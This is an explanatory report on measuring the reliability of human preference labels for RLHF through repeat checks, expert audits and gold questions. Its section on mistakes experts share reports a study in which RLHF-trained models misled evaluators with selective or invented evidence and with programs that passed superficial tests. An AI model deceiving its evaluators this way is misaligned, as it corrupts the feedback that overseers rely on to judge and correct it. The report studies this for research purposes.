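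| Expert error rate (f) | Annotator error rate (e) | Expert's share of 23 mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | none |
| 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | about 16% | about 8 |

If the expert is wrong on one pair in ten, more than a third of the apparent errors are the expert's own. If f is 23%, all of them could be. If f is higher than D, the formula gives a negative error rate. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the estimate of f came from harder pairs or the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

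Correcting for the expert's errors also makes the result less certain. In the audit of 100 pairs, the interval for D was 16% to 32%. If f is exactly 10%, the interval for e is wider, from about 7% to 28%. In practice the team doesn't know f exactly, which adds more uncertainty.

### How often do experts and annotators agree?

In the 209-pair comparison by Yan and colleagues, the measured agreement between two groups of annotators depends heavily on how ties are treated. The "expert group" consisted of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the other group came from the general public. Each group judged whether the first response in each pair was better than, worse than, or as good as the second. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other didn't.

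In what Yan and colleagues call the good/bad samples, the groups agreed on 77% and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%, so one group must have called a tie on the other 16.5%. Dropping those ties as well leaves opposite verdicts on about 8% of the remaining pairs. The disagreement rate for the same labels is therefore 30%, 23% or 8%, depending on the rule. Most of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference worth reporting, rather than which response was better.

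Early work at AI companies found quite different rates of agreement between researchers and labelers. OpenAI's main figure for its summarisation labelers was 77%, with a range from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% in the best case. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the Anthropic-HH dataset, reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Random choices would give 50% agreement, so Anthropic's figure is 13 points above chance and OpenAI's is 27 points above.

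The difference probably comes largely from how the companies ran their projects. OpenAI trained its labelers on shared examples, told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It kept workers based on the quality of their writing and measured agreement only afterwards. A low D can therefore mean that annotators have learned to choose as the researchers do, which is good if the researchers' preferences are the ones the project is meant to capture.

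Two other well-known sets of figures are easy to misread as audit results. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the 73% and 77% agreement rates compare labelers with one another, so no expert was involved. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) does compare its authors with hired labelers, and reports 38% agreement on one task and 46% on another. These rates are low partly because there were more than two options, and random guessing would have given 25%. The formula for D does not apply there, since with more than two options two people can both be wrong and still disagree.

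More recent comparisons of experts with other annotators mostly concern narrower judgments than overall preference. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had graduate students in clinical fields score AI responses to people seeking mental-health support on 20 attributes, such as how directive the response was. The students whom the researchers retained matched the labels of three experts 78.8% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates agreement, because adjacent scores could count as a match for six of the attributes and the students attended a workshop to resolve disagreements between two rounds of scoring.

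*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where the median expert considered the replies dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One dissenting crowdworker was enough to count a conversation, so the 48% is not a disagreement rate, but the contrast suggests that the crowdworkers missed something the experts could all see.

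### How often do experts agree with one another?

Liu and colleagues point out that a team relying on an expert needs a way to assess the expert. The simplest way is to have two experts label the same pairs independently. If both experts have the same error rate f and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2f(1 − f) of pairs, and the team can solve for f the same way it solves for e in a repeat check.

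Experts often disagree with one another on overall preferences. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupations compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed 71% of the time. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found nearly the same rate, 71.4%, in a much larger set of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, each judged by three experts. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

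Experts can agree almost perfectly on narrow questions, but they apparently find some qualities harder to judge. In *MKA* (2026), three domain raters decided whether AI work met individual factual, quantitative or structural requirements, and any two gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The researchers had filtered for substantive requirements of these kinds, so the rate may not carry over to vaguer criteria. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how soothing the responses were but only 0.40 for "endorse", with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

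The table shows what these rates would imply for an annotator with a D of 23%, if each pair had a right answer and experts had the same error rate on the audited pairs.

| Judgment | Agreement between raters | Implied expert error rate (f) | Annotator error rate (e) if D is 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual requirements, *MKA* | 99.8% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Correct or incorrect answers, *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | 92.7% | 4% | 21% |
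| Preferred summary, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| Preferred report, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 17% | 9% |
| Preferred professional work, *GDPval* | 71% | 18% | 8% |

So the same audit result could mean that an annotator gets nearly a quarter of labels wrong or fewer than a tenth. If a team reports D without measuring how well its experts agree, readers lack most of the information they need to interpret it.

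An annotator who receives harder pairs will also have a higher D than an equally careful colleague. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators agreed less when the systems being compared were close in quality, and substantially more when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems. To compare annotators fairly, the team should give them some of the same pairs, or at least draw their pairs from the same pool.

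### Careful people and close calls

In the summarisation row of the table, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, but labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2. The formulas convert these figures into error rates of 16% for the researchers and 10% for the labelers they were auditing. A more plausible explanation for the disagreement is that many of the comparisons were too close to have a right answer. The researchers attributed much of the noise to difficult and subjective comparisons.

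Liu and colleagues have a version of the formula that doesn't need right answers. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response in a pair, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. They choose the same response with probability p·pₑ + (1 − p)(1 − pₑ), which simplifies to (1 + c)/2, where

$$c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The value of c is 1 if both are certain to prefer the same response, 0 if either of them is undecided, and −1 if they are certain to disagree. A careless label matches the expert's half the time. Averaging over all the pairs, with c̄ as the average of c and η as the annotator's care rate,

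$$D = \frac{1-\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1-2D}{\bar{c}}$$

If every preference were certain and shared, c̄ would be 1, and a mismatch rate D of 23% would mean that 46% of the labels were careless. With the same D, the careless rate is 10% if c̄ is 0.6 and zero if c̄ is 0.54. In the last case, all the mismatches are differences between two people who were both paying attention.

The audit alone can't measure c̄, just as a repeat check alone can't measure how often careful annotators agree with themselves. Agreement between two attentive experts gives a rough estimate of c̄ if careful annotators have similar preferences to theirs. An agreement rate of 73% implies a c̄ of 0.46. With a D of 23%, the formula then gives OpenAI's labelers a care rate of 117%, which is impossible, but the margins of error are large enough for chance to explain it. The result is best read as showing no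 sign of carelessness, even though labelers and researchers disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs.

To assess an annotator, the team has to compare the expert's labels with that annotator's own labels. A majority label is less noisy than an individual one, so a low D for majority labels doesn't show that each annotator is doing well. Where OpenAI had enough overlapping labels, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

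### Gold questions

A gold question is a pair with a previously agreed answer that the team mixes unannounced into ordinary work. It is in effect an audit in which the experts judge the pairs in advance. Because the team can put the same question to every annotator, it is practical to have several experts discuss the answer until they are confident of it, which keeps f low. The team can also score annotators immediately.

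The hard part is choosing the pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two criteria. The answer should be certain, because when careful people split evenly on a pair, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The pair should also resemble the rest of the work, so that annotators treat it the same way.

To find such pairs, they use an existing reward model to calculate the probability that people would prefer the first response in each unlabelled pair. The further this probability is from 50%, the more certain the model is. They rank the pairs by certainty and keep the top few tens to about a hundred, since annotators may learn to recognise a very small set. Experts can then review the list and remove unsuitable pairs.

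On most of the six preference datasets tested, one reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. An unscreened gold set could therefore still have an error rate of several percent. A reward model may also be confident for a bad reason, such as a large difference in length between the responses. This makes expert screening more important than its optional status in the method suggests.

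Liu, Cai and colleagues then tested the criteria on 90 people recruited online. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half got real gold questions as checks. The other half got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common device in surveys. People who passed both real gold questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed at least one, a gap of 11 points. For the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points.

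The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment is too small to establish the effect. With seven ordinary pairs per person and 45 people per version, a difference of four points between the gaps is less than one standard error. The participants also knew that one question was a check and that their bonus depended on it, unlike annotators given unannounced gold questions. The seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the experiment doesn't show how well gold questions predict performance on pairs that are hard to judge.

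Gold questions are useful because their answers are certain, but this also limits what their error rate measures. On these pairs, c̄ is close to 1, so the careless rate is about twice the share of wrong answers if inattention is the only cause. But the team picks gold questions because they are easy, so they are biased in the opposite direction from flagged labels. An annotator who reads attentively but can't follow the chemistry may answer all of them correctly, so an expert still has to label a random sample of ordinary work to estimate its error rate.

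## Which bad labels does each check miss?

A repeat check misses any mistake that the annotator would make again, and an expert audit misses any mistake that the expert would also make. Both can also flag good labels as bad. The table shows how each check responds to eight possible causes of a label.

| What lies behind the label | Repeat check | Expert audit |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Detects: half of these choices reverse | Detects: half of these choices differ from the expert's |
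| Fatigue | Detects random slips, but misses a change of standard if the annotator is equally tired both times | Detects both, unless the expert works under the same strain |
| Weak preference | False alarm: careful choices reverse | False alarm: two careful people choose differently |
| Length or style habit | Misses: the habit gives the same choice again | Detects, unless the expert has the same habit |
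| Misread guideline | Misses: the same reading gives the same choice | Detects, if the expert reads the guideline as intended |
| Missing domain knowledge | Detects guesses, but misses confident mistakes | Detects both, if the expert knows the subject and has time to check |
| Legitimate minority taste | Correctly passes the label | False alarm: the expert's taste is different |
| Answer copied from an AI model | Usually misses: the model tends to repeat its choice | Detects only the copied answers that are wrong |

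Both checks measure random guessing well. They also detect errors from fatigue, but only as an average. If an annotator gets 2% of labels wrong in the first six hours of a shift and 20% in the last two, the error rate for the day is 6.5%. Neither check would show that the last two hours produce more than three quarters of the errors unless the team also looks at the time of each label.

Screening annotators for attention doesn't remove weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent scores persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

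### Mistakes the annotator would repeat

Suppose an annotator's habit of preferring longer responses leads to the wrong choice on 10% of pairs. The annotator also clicks on the wrong response by accident on 5% of all pairs, whichever response they meant to choose. Out of 1,000 labels, the habit affects 100. Of these, 95 are wrong and 5 are right because the annotator accidentally clicked on the better response. Accidental clicks also make 45 of the other 900 labels wrong. In total, 140 labels are wrong, so an expert who is never wrong would measure an error rate of 14%.

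A repeat check detects only the slips. The annotator's two answers to a pair differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, whether or not the habit affects that pair. The simple formula converts this disagreement rate, d, into an error rate of 5%. The true error rate is outside even the wider range of 5% to 9.5%, which allows some pairs to be harder than others, because this annotator is wrong far more than half the time on the 100 affected pairs.

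In general, if the habit gives the wrong choice on a share h of pairs and the annotator slips at a rate u on all of them,

$$d = 2u(1-u), \qquad e = u + h(1-2u)$$

The first equation doesn't contain h, so if the habit spoiled 30% of pairs instead of 10%, the error rate would rise to 32% but d would still be 9.5%. A team with both a repeat rate and a reliable audit can solve for h, which here is (14% − 5%)/0.9, or 10%.

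Someone who misreads the guidelines produces the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as informative will choose the more informative response again when the pair is repeated. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the responses or comparing the annotator's answers on related items won't expose the misreading either, because the annotator has a real and stable preference, though for the wrong quality.

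To find misread criteria, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or statistically comparing how different groups respond to the same items. An expert audit can also help if someone reads the mismatched pairs and doesn't just look at D. If most of those pairs contain an informative response and a comforting one, the annotator probably understands helpfulness differently from the expert. But if the guidelines just ask for "the more helpful response", the expert's reading is no more official than the annotator's, and the team should rewrite the guidelines before blaming anyone.

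A lack of knowledge can look like either carelessness or a habit. An annotator who guesses between two chemistry answers will often reverse the choice when asked again, but one who picks whichever answer sounds more confident rarely will. The repeat check is therefore better at finding annotators who know they can't judge the answers than those who think they can.

### Mistakes the expert shares

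An audit of the annotator who favors long answers gives a D of 14% only if the expert doesn't favor them too. If the expert makes the same mistake on all of the affected pairs and is otherwise right, D falls to 5%. If the expert makes it on half of them, D is 9.5%. Using a second expert to estimate the first one's error rate won't help if both favor long answers, because they will agree with each other.

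Shared mistakes are most likely when a wrong response is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness.

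The evaluators also became easier to fool. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of its answers from before training and 65% of those from after. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 47% to 70%, and for programs it rose by 18 percentage points. In the worst case, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is higher than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options.

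Carelessness is unlikely to explain the evaluators' errors, because Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programming students, tested their skills and paid them more for correct verdicts. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use. An annotator who believes invented evidence will probably believe it again in a repeat check, and a hurried expert may believe it too.

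In the programming results, evaluators' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program worked, but 0.63 with one another's. If correctness had been the only thing linking two people's ratings, they would have had a correlation of only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Something else must also have made their ratings similar. Perhaps they all thought of the same few tests.

The two models had only about seven billion parameters each, and people judged one response at a time instead of choosing between two, so the percentages don't apply to audits of current preference data. But the study suggests that time and tools matter as well as qualifications when teams choose experts. Its standard of correctness came from people with no time limit for the passages, and from an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs. An expert with a good degree and three minutes per pair may miss errors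 that a less qualified person with an hour and the right tools would find.

### What lay annotators miss

An audit is most useful where experts notice things that annotators miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, 94 adults without clinical training read posts by distressed Reddit users. Each post came with three AI replies, written in the model's default manner, as a friend and as a therapist. The replies written as a friend more often endorsed the user's view of events, such as by agreeing with their judgment of another person. About three participants rated each reply. Two clinically trained raters both confirmed 30 endorsements, and most of the participants rating the reply noticed the endorsement in only 18 of those cases (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%).

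These people were answering a rubric question directly about endorsement. An annotator who just picks the better reply is even less likely to take it into account, and participants did rate the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. If a project's guidelines penalised endorsement, the rule might have little effect on its labels. A repeat check wouldn't show this, because an annotator who chose a reply for some other reason, such as its warmth, could easily choose it again for the same reason. An audit might show it, but the two trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement, so a single expert would also miss some cases.

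*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. A labeler who can't detect the inaccuracy has to choose on other grounds and may make the same choice each time, so a repeat check could miss the bad label here too.

Expertise matters less when one response is much better than the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers to questions about medication with a chatbot's. The beginner preferred the physician's answer in 99% of 70 cases, the advanced evaluator in 97% and the expert in 100%. Yet they found factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers, respectively, and agreed poorly on which answers contained errors. An audit of these preferences would give a D close to zero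 even though the three people had noticed different faults. If the chatbot had written both answers in each pair, the choice would have depended much more on spotting the errors, and the beginner's labels would probably have differed more from the expert's.

### Sincere preferences that an audit counts as errors

Suppose the guidelines don't mention length, and an annotator prefers short answers while the expert prefers detailed ones. If length decides 20% of pairs, and the two agree on the rest, D is 20%. A team that counts every mismatch as a mistake will report 200 bad labels in 1,000 when there are none. If the team instead attributes the mismatches to coin-flipping and assumes that careful people always agree, it will estimate a careless rate of 40%. Comparing two experts may make this worse. If both prefer detail, they will agree on every pair, which seems to confirm that careful people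 don't differ. The repeat check gives the better answer here, since the annotator never reverses a choice.

A real case comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compared imitations of 50 well-known authors' styles by trained writers and AI models. Two groups of readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The 28 expert readers had studied creative writing at graduate level, and the 516 general readers were college-educated people recruited online. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts' odds of choosing the AI excerpt for writing quality were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers favoured the AI excerpt by odds of 1.8 to 1.

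Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the general readers' choices as a distinct preference rather than noise. The overall lean in those choices supports this view, because random clicking would have produced no lean. But general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.08 for writing quality, compared with 0.41 among the experts. Each general reader may have a settled taste that differs from other readers', or many of them may have had weak preferences that leaned slightly toward the smoother text. Giving the same readers the same pairs again would help distinguish these explanations, but comparing their choices with an expert's would not.

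*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) gives some evidence that readers have settled tastes. It grouped readers of human and AI stories by the textual features that went with their judgments and found two main types. One type, mostly lay readers, gave weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary. Choices that follow textual features are not random, but they could reflect habit as easily as considered taste.

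The gap between experts and lay readers also depends on the texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used a similar comparison, the expert majority preferred the human excerpt for writing quality 82.7% of the time, 38.7 points more often than the lay majority did. If the two groups judged the same pairs, their verdicts must have differed on at least 38.7% of them. After the researchers trained the AI further on the authors' own books, the gap shrank to 6.7 points, mainly because the experts chose the AI's excerpts more often. A team that audited lay annotators before and after such a change of model could see D drop sharply and wrongly conclude that the annotators had improved.

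The lay readers' choices are errors if the goal is prose good enough for trained writers. If the goal is text that the public enjoys, those labels should be kept, and the experts are the wrong auditors. The experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may also have been especially receptive to writing like their own, because they had written the human excerpts, though none judged their own.

Even within a profession, the audit result can depend on which expert the team hires. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), pairs of experts gave a counselling session exactly the same rating only 42% to 47% of the time. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling transcripts on five scales. On four of them, a single expert's ratings had a reliability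 of 0.20 to 0.26, so about a quarter or less of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the transcripts. The whole panel's average rating had a reliability of about 0.8 on those scales. On the fifth scale, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, partly because the simulated clients gave the counsellor little resistance to respond to. These are ratings on a scale, not choices between two responses, but a team that audits judgments of this kind with one expert will often record differences from that expert's personal standard as annotator errors.

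A repeat check can favor some tastes over others, at least on a rating scale. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, out of 100, than the less consistent half. The lenient annotators may have taken less care. Another possible explanation is that a person who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to vary, while one whose scores lie in the middle can drift in both directions. If so, the check would penalize people for moderate views. A choice between two responses largely avoids this problem because there are no middle scores.

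### Changes within one annotator

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that an annotator's standard, treated so far as constant, may change with working conditions. It defines a rater state as a person's current mood, attention and self-control, and a rater state shift as a lasting change in that state under the pressures of the job. The shift becomes a confound when it alters the person's labels. The paper hypothesises that annotators under sustained distress come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

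If strain makes annotators favor comforting responses, collecting more labels wouldn't average out the effect. If strained annotators supply 20% of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points. Annotators who share a workplace may also shift in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.1 between annotators within groups of 200, the labels of 1,000 annotators would carry only as much information as those of 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

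The paper contains no data from human annotators. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and its planned pilot would measure the responses of three versions of one AI model. The hypothesis is plausible but untested.

A repeat check could test whether strain changes an annotator's choices if the team timed the two labels to compare rested and strained days. Suppose an annotator slips on 5% of pairs, and strain changes the intended choice on a further 10%. If the annotator is strained on both occasions, or rested on both, the disagreement rate d is 9.5% and the check misses the shift. If one label comes from a rested day and the other from a strained one, d rises to 17.6%. In most of the extra reversals, the annotator would pick the comforting response when strained. An audit could also reveal the shift, but an expert who reads the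 same distressing material all day might drift in the same way.

### Gaming the checks

Liu and colleagues point out that annotators may choose how much care to take once they know how the company monitors them. They assume that annotators save effort by flipping coins, but that is a poor strategy if pay depends on consistency. Always choosing the longer response takes a few seconds and produces no reversals, so it would earn the full bonus. Swapping the sides doesn't expose this rule, because the same response is longer on either side. If the guidelines favour the longer response on 70% of pairs, the annotator's error rate is 30%. Someone who flipped a coin on half of all pairs and was right on the rest would have a lower error rate, 25%, but would fail the check. Annotators can also pass the check by keeping notes of their earlier choices.

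Annotators can game audits in other ways. If they know that the expert samples the first week of each month, they can label carefully only that week, so the team should sample from the whole period and not announce the dates. Those who learn the expert's tastes can label to match them. If the project lets annotators skip pairs, they can improve both rates by leaving the hard ones to colleagues.

Copying from an AI model is harder to catch because the copied labels may be correct. An annotator pastes the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and records its choice. If the chatbot makes the same choice when asked again, the repeat check finds nothing. The expert finds only the pairs the chatbot got wrong, and can't tell a copied mistake from the annotator's own. The company then pays for human preferences but gets a model's, including any bias the model has toward its own style. If several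 annotators use the same chatbot, their agreement will look like evidence that the labels are correct.

Shvets suggests that unusual stability could reveal such annotators. In the study of Sumerian myths, three AI models matched their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, far above the human reader's. But the models' runs were almost simultaneous, unlike the human's, so Shvets instead proposes comparing how consistently an annotator places segment boundaries with how consistently they assign labels. The human was far more consistent on boundaries, with a gap of 0.30 to 0.45 in kappa, while the models showed no such regular gap. This evidence comes from only one human reader, and on one of the three myths a model's gap was as large as the human's.

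A choice between two responses has no boundaries to compare with the label, so a team monitoring preferences for chatbot use would have only an annotator's overall stability as evidence. That evidence is weak, because easy pairs, a good memory, a short wait between rounds, real expertise or a simple rule such as "pick the longer one" can all make a person as consistent as a chatbot. Suspecting chatbot use is still reasonable, since Shvets cites a 2023 study in which 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. A more direct test is to run the same pairs through the popular chatbots and look at those where a chatbot's choice differs from that of most careful people. An annotator who agrees with the same chatbot on nearly all of those pairs deserves a closer look.

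## How many checks does each method need to spot a careless annotator?

Repeat checks and expert audits can both detect an annotator who chooses at random, but both need more than a handful of pairs, because careful annotators also reverse their choices and disagree with experts. Liu and colleagues calculate how many pairs a team must check to distinguish a careful annotator from one who chooses at random on a fifth of pairs. They conclude that repeats usually need fewer pairs than audits. This holds if careful annotators match their own earlier choices more often than they match an expert's.

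### The model behind the comparison

The model assumes that the care rate η is the same for every pair, while p, the probability that a careful annotator chooses the first response, differs from pair to pair. This probability is close to 1 or 0 when nearly all careful people would make the same choice, and close to 0.5 when they would split. In one of the paper's examples of a close call, a user asks for tips on getting the most out of a seminar, and both responses recommend preparing, taking notes, asking questions and following up with people afterwards.

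The audit formula derived earlier lets the expert's preferences differ from the annotator's. If the expert's choice is instead another draw from p, the expected agreement, with E denoting the average over all pairs, is

$$\text{audit agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,E\!\left[(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2\right]$$

The earlier formula for repeats treats care as a fresh draw each time. In terms of careful self-agreement s, it gives

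$$\text{repeat agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta^2\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The paper has η here instead of η² because it assumes that a careful first label gets a matching second label with a fixed probability, 1 − δ/2, however careless the annotator is. That probability corresponds to s, so the paper's formula is 1/2 + η(s − 1/2). This formula would suit an annotator who always reads the short pairs and never the long ones, because attention then depends on the pair and is the same both times. Fresh draws of attention for each label better describe lapses in concentration.

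If s is 80% and an annotator matches 75% of earlier choices, the estimated care rate is 83% under the paper's formula and 91% with fresh draws.

### From agreement rates to sample sizes

Suppose the team will accept a 5% chance of flagging an annotator who is always careful, and wants an 80% chance of flagging one who is careful 80% of the time. Let a₁ be the expected agreement for the first annotator and a₂ for the second. With the usual normal approximation, the number of pairs needed is

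$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)} + 0.842\sqrt{a_2(1-a_2)}}{a_1-a_2}\right)^2$$

The constants come from the normal curve, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. The square roots measure how much each match rate varies by chance, and the denominator is the gap the team is trying to detect.

In an audit where every p is 0.9 or 0.1, the always-careful annotator matches the expert on 82% of pairs and the other annotator on 75.6%, a gap of 6.4 points. The fraction is then 15.5, and squaring it gives 241 checks.

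| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, p is 0.9 or 0.1 | 82% | 75.6% | 241 |
| Expert audit, p is 0.7 or 0.3 | 58% | 56.4% | about 5,900 |
| Repeat check, s is 80% | 80% | 69.2% | 94 |
| Repeat check, s is 68% | 68% | 61.5% | 330 |

An expert audit needs many more checks when pairs are close. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its distance from 0.5 halves. The audit formula squares that distance, so the gap between the two annotators shrinks to a quarter, from 6.4 points to 1.6. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, which makes it 16 times as large, and extra noise from the lower agreement raises that to about 24 times. The expert would have to review 5,900 close pairs, which would take an annotator almost six weeks to label at 1,000 pairs a week, the workload Liu and colleagues use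 as an illustration.

Both methods also need more checks when an annotator is careless less often. To catch an annotator who is careful 90% of the time, expert audits need about 930 pairs if p is 0.9 or 0.1, while repeat checks need about 324 repeats if s is 80%.

The repeat figures assume that the annotator judges each repeated item afresh. If the annotator remembers and copies half of the first answers, including any that were coin flips, the gap in mismatch rates halves and the number of repeats needed rises from 94 to about 218. The figures also assume that whether the annotator is careful is drawn independently each time, so carelessness on either pass can cause a mismatch. Under the paper's formula, carelessness can cause a mismatch on only one pass, and about three times as many repeats are needed.

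| Careful self-agreement (s) | Repeats needed, fresh draws of care | Repeats needed, paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 35 | 104 |
| 80% | 94 | 293 |
| 68% | 330 | about 1,060 |

With s at 80%, the paper's formula would make repeat checks slightly less efficient than audits of clear pairs, so the formula is not the reason repeat checks look efficient.

### Why Liu and colleagues favour repeats

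The theoretical comparison uses minimax lower bounds. No estimate of η can have an average error below such a bound for every possible value of η. For n audited pairs, the bound is proportional to 1/(c̄√n), where c̄ is the average strength of agreement between careful annotators and the expert. If both draw from the same p, c̄ is 4E[(p − 1/2)²]. For n repeats, the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − δ)√n).

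Repeats therefore have the smaller lower bound when 1 − δ is larger than c̄. This happens when a careful annotator is more likely to match their own earlier choice (probability 1 − δ/2) than to match the expert (probability (1 + c̄)/2). Comparing the lower bounds shows which method is better here because, for both methods, rescaling the observed agreement rate gives an estimate whose error shrinks at the same rate as the bound. Lower bounds alone wouldn't normally be enough, since a method may do much worse than its bound.

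If an annotator's care is drawn afresh each time they label a pair, repeats can need fewer pairs than audits even when careful people match the expert slightly more often than they match themselves. For example, when the audited pairs have a p of 0.9 or 0.1, careful people agree with the expert 82% of the time, but repeats need fewer pairs as long as s, the rate at which careful people agree with themselves, is above about 71%.

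The paper also uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely each checked pair pins down the care rate. Write c for c̄ in an audit or for 1 − δ in a repeat check. The information per pair is

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

and the standard error of the estimated care rate is about 1/√(nI). For an annotator with a care rate of 80%, 100 audited pairs give a standard error of 13 percentage points when p is 0.9 or 0.1. When p is 0.7 or 0.3, it is 62 points, which makes the estimate useless. By the paper's formula, 100 repeats give a standard error of 15 points if s is 80% and 6 points if s is 99%.

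Estimating an annotator's care rate precisely takes more checks than flagging the annotator as careless. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 720 audits of the clearer pairs, or about 370 repeats if care is drawn afresh each time and s is 80%.

### The evidence from four datasets

Liu and colleagues estimated p in four preference datasets to see how contested real pairs are. They used reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, and for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback they used the scores that came with the responses. Most pairs in Skywork were clear, but most in the other three datasets were close calls.

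In those three, even the best possible audit needs 100 to 500 pairs to reduce the combined chance of a false alarm and a miss to a reasonable level. For Skywork, it needs far fewer.

These figures come from a lower bound that favors audits, because it allows the test to use the exact value of p for every pair, which no expert knows. For example, if p is always 0.9 or 0.1, the bound would allow a combined error of 25% with 24 pairs, but the best real test needs about 100.

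To test repeats, the researchers simulated 10,000 careful and 10,000 less careful annotators at each setting and counted the wrong verdicts. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the simulated repeats made fewer errors than the lower bound for audits, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF. Repeats can beat that bound because they use extra data from the second label.

The values of δ in the simulations are assumptions, because nobody labelled anything twice. In related simulations of bonus schemes, the default δ is 0.02, which puts s at 99%, and the highest value tested is 0.20, which puts s at 90%. The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would correspond to a δ of 0.64 if all the participants were careful. Under the paper's own formula, a team needs 27 repeats if s is 99% and more than 1,000 if s is 68%, though 68% may be too pessimistic for ordinary labelling.

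The estimates of p may also make audits look worse than they are. A reward model that can't distinguish the better response will give a p near 0.5, even if every careful person would choose the same one. Liu and colleagues adjusted the reward models' probabilities to match the labels recorded in the datasets, but some of those labels may be random. If a fifth of them are, a true p of 0.9 would be estimated as 0.82. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the scores, and people may clearly prefer one response even when GPT-4 scored the two almost equally.

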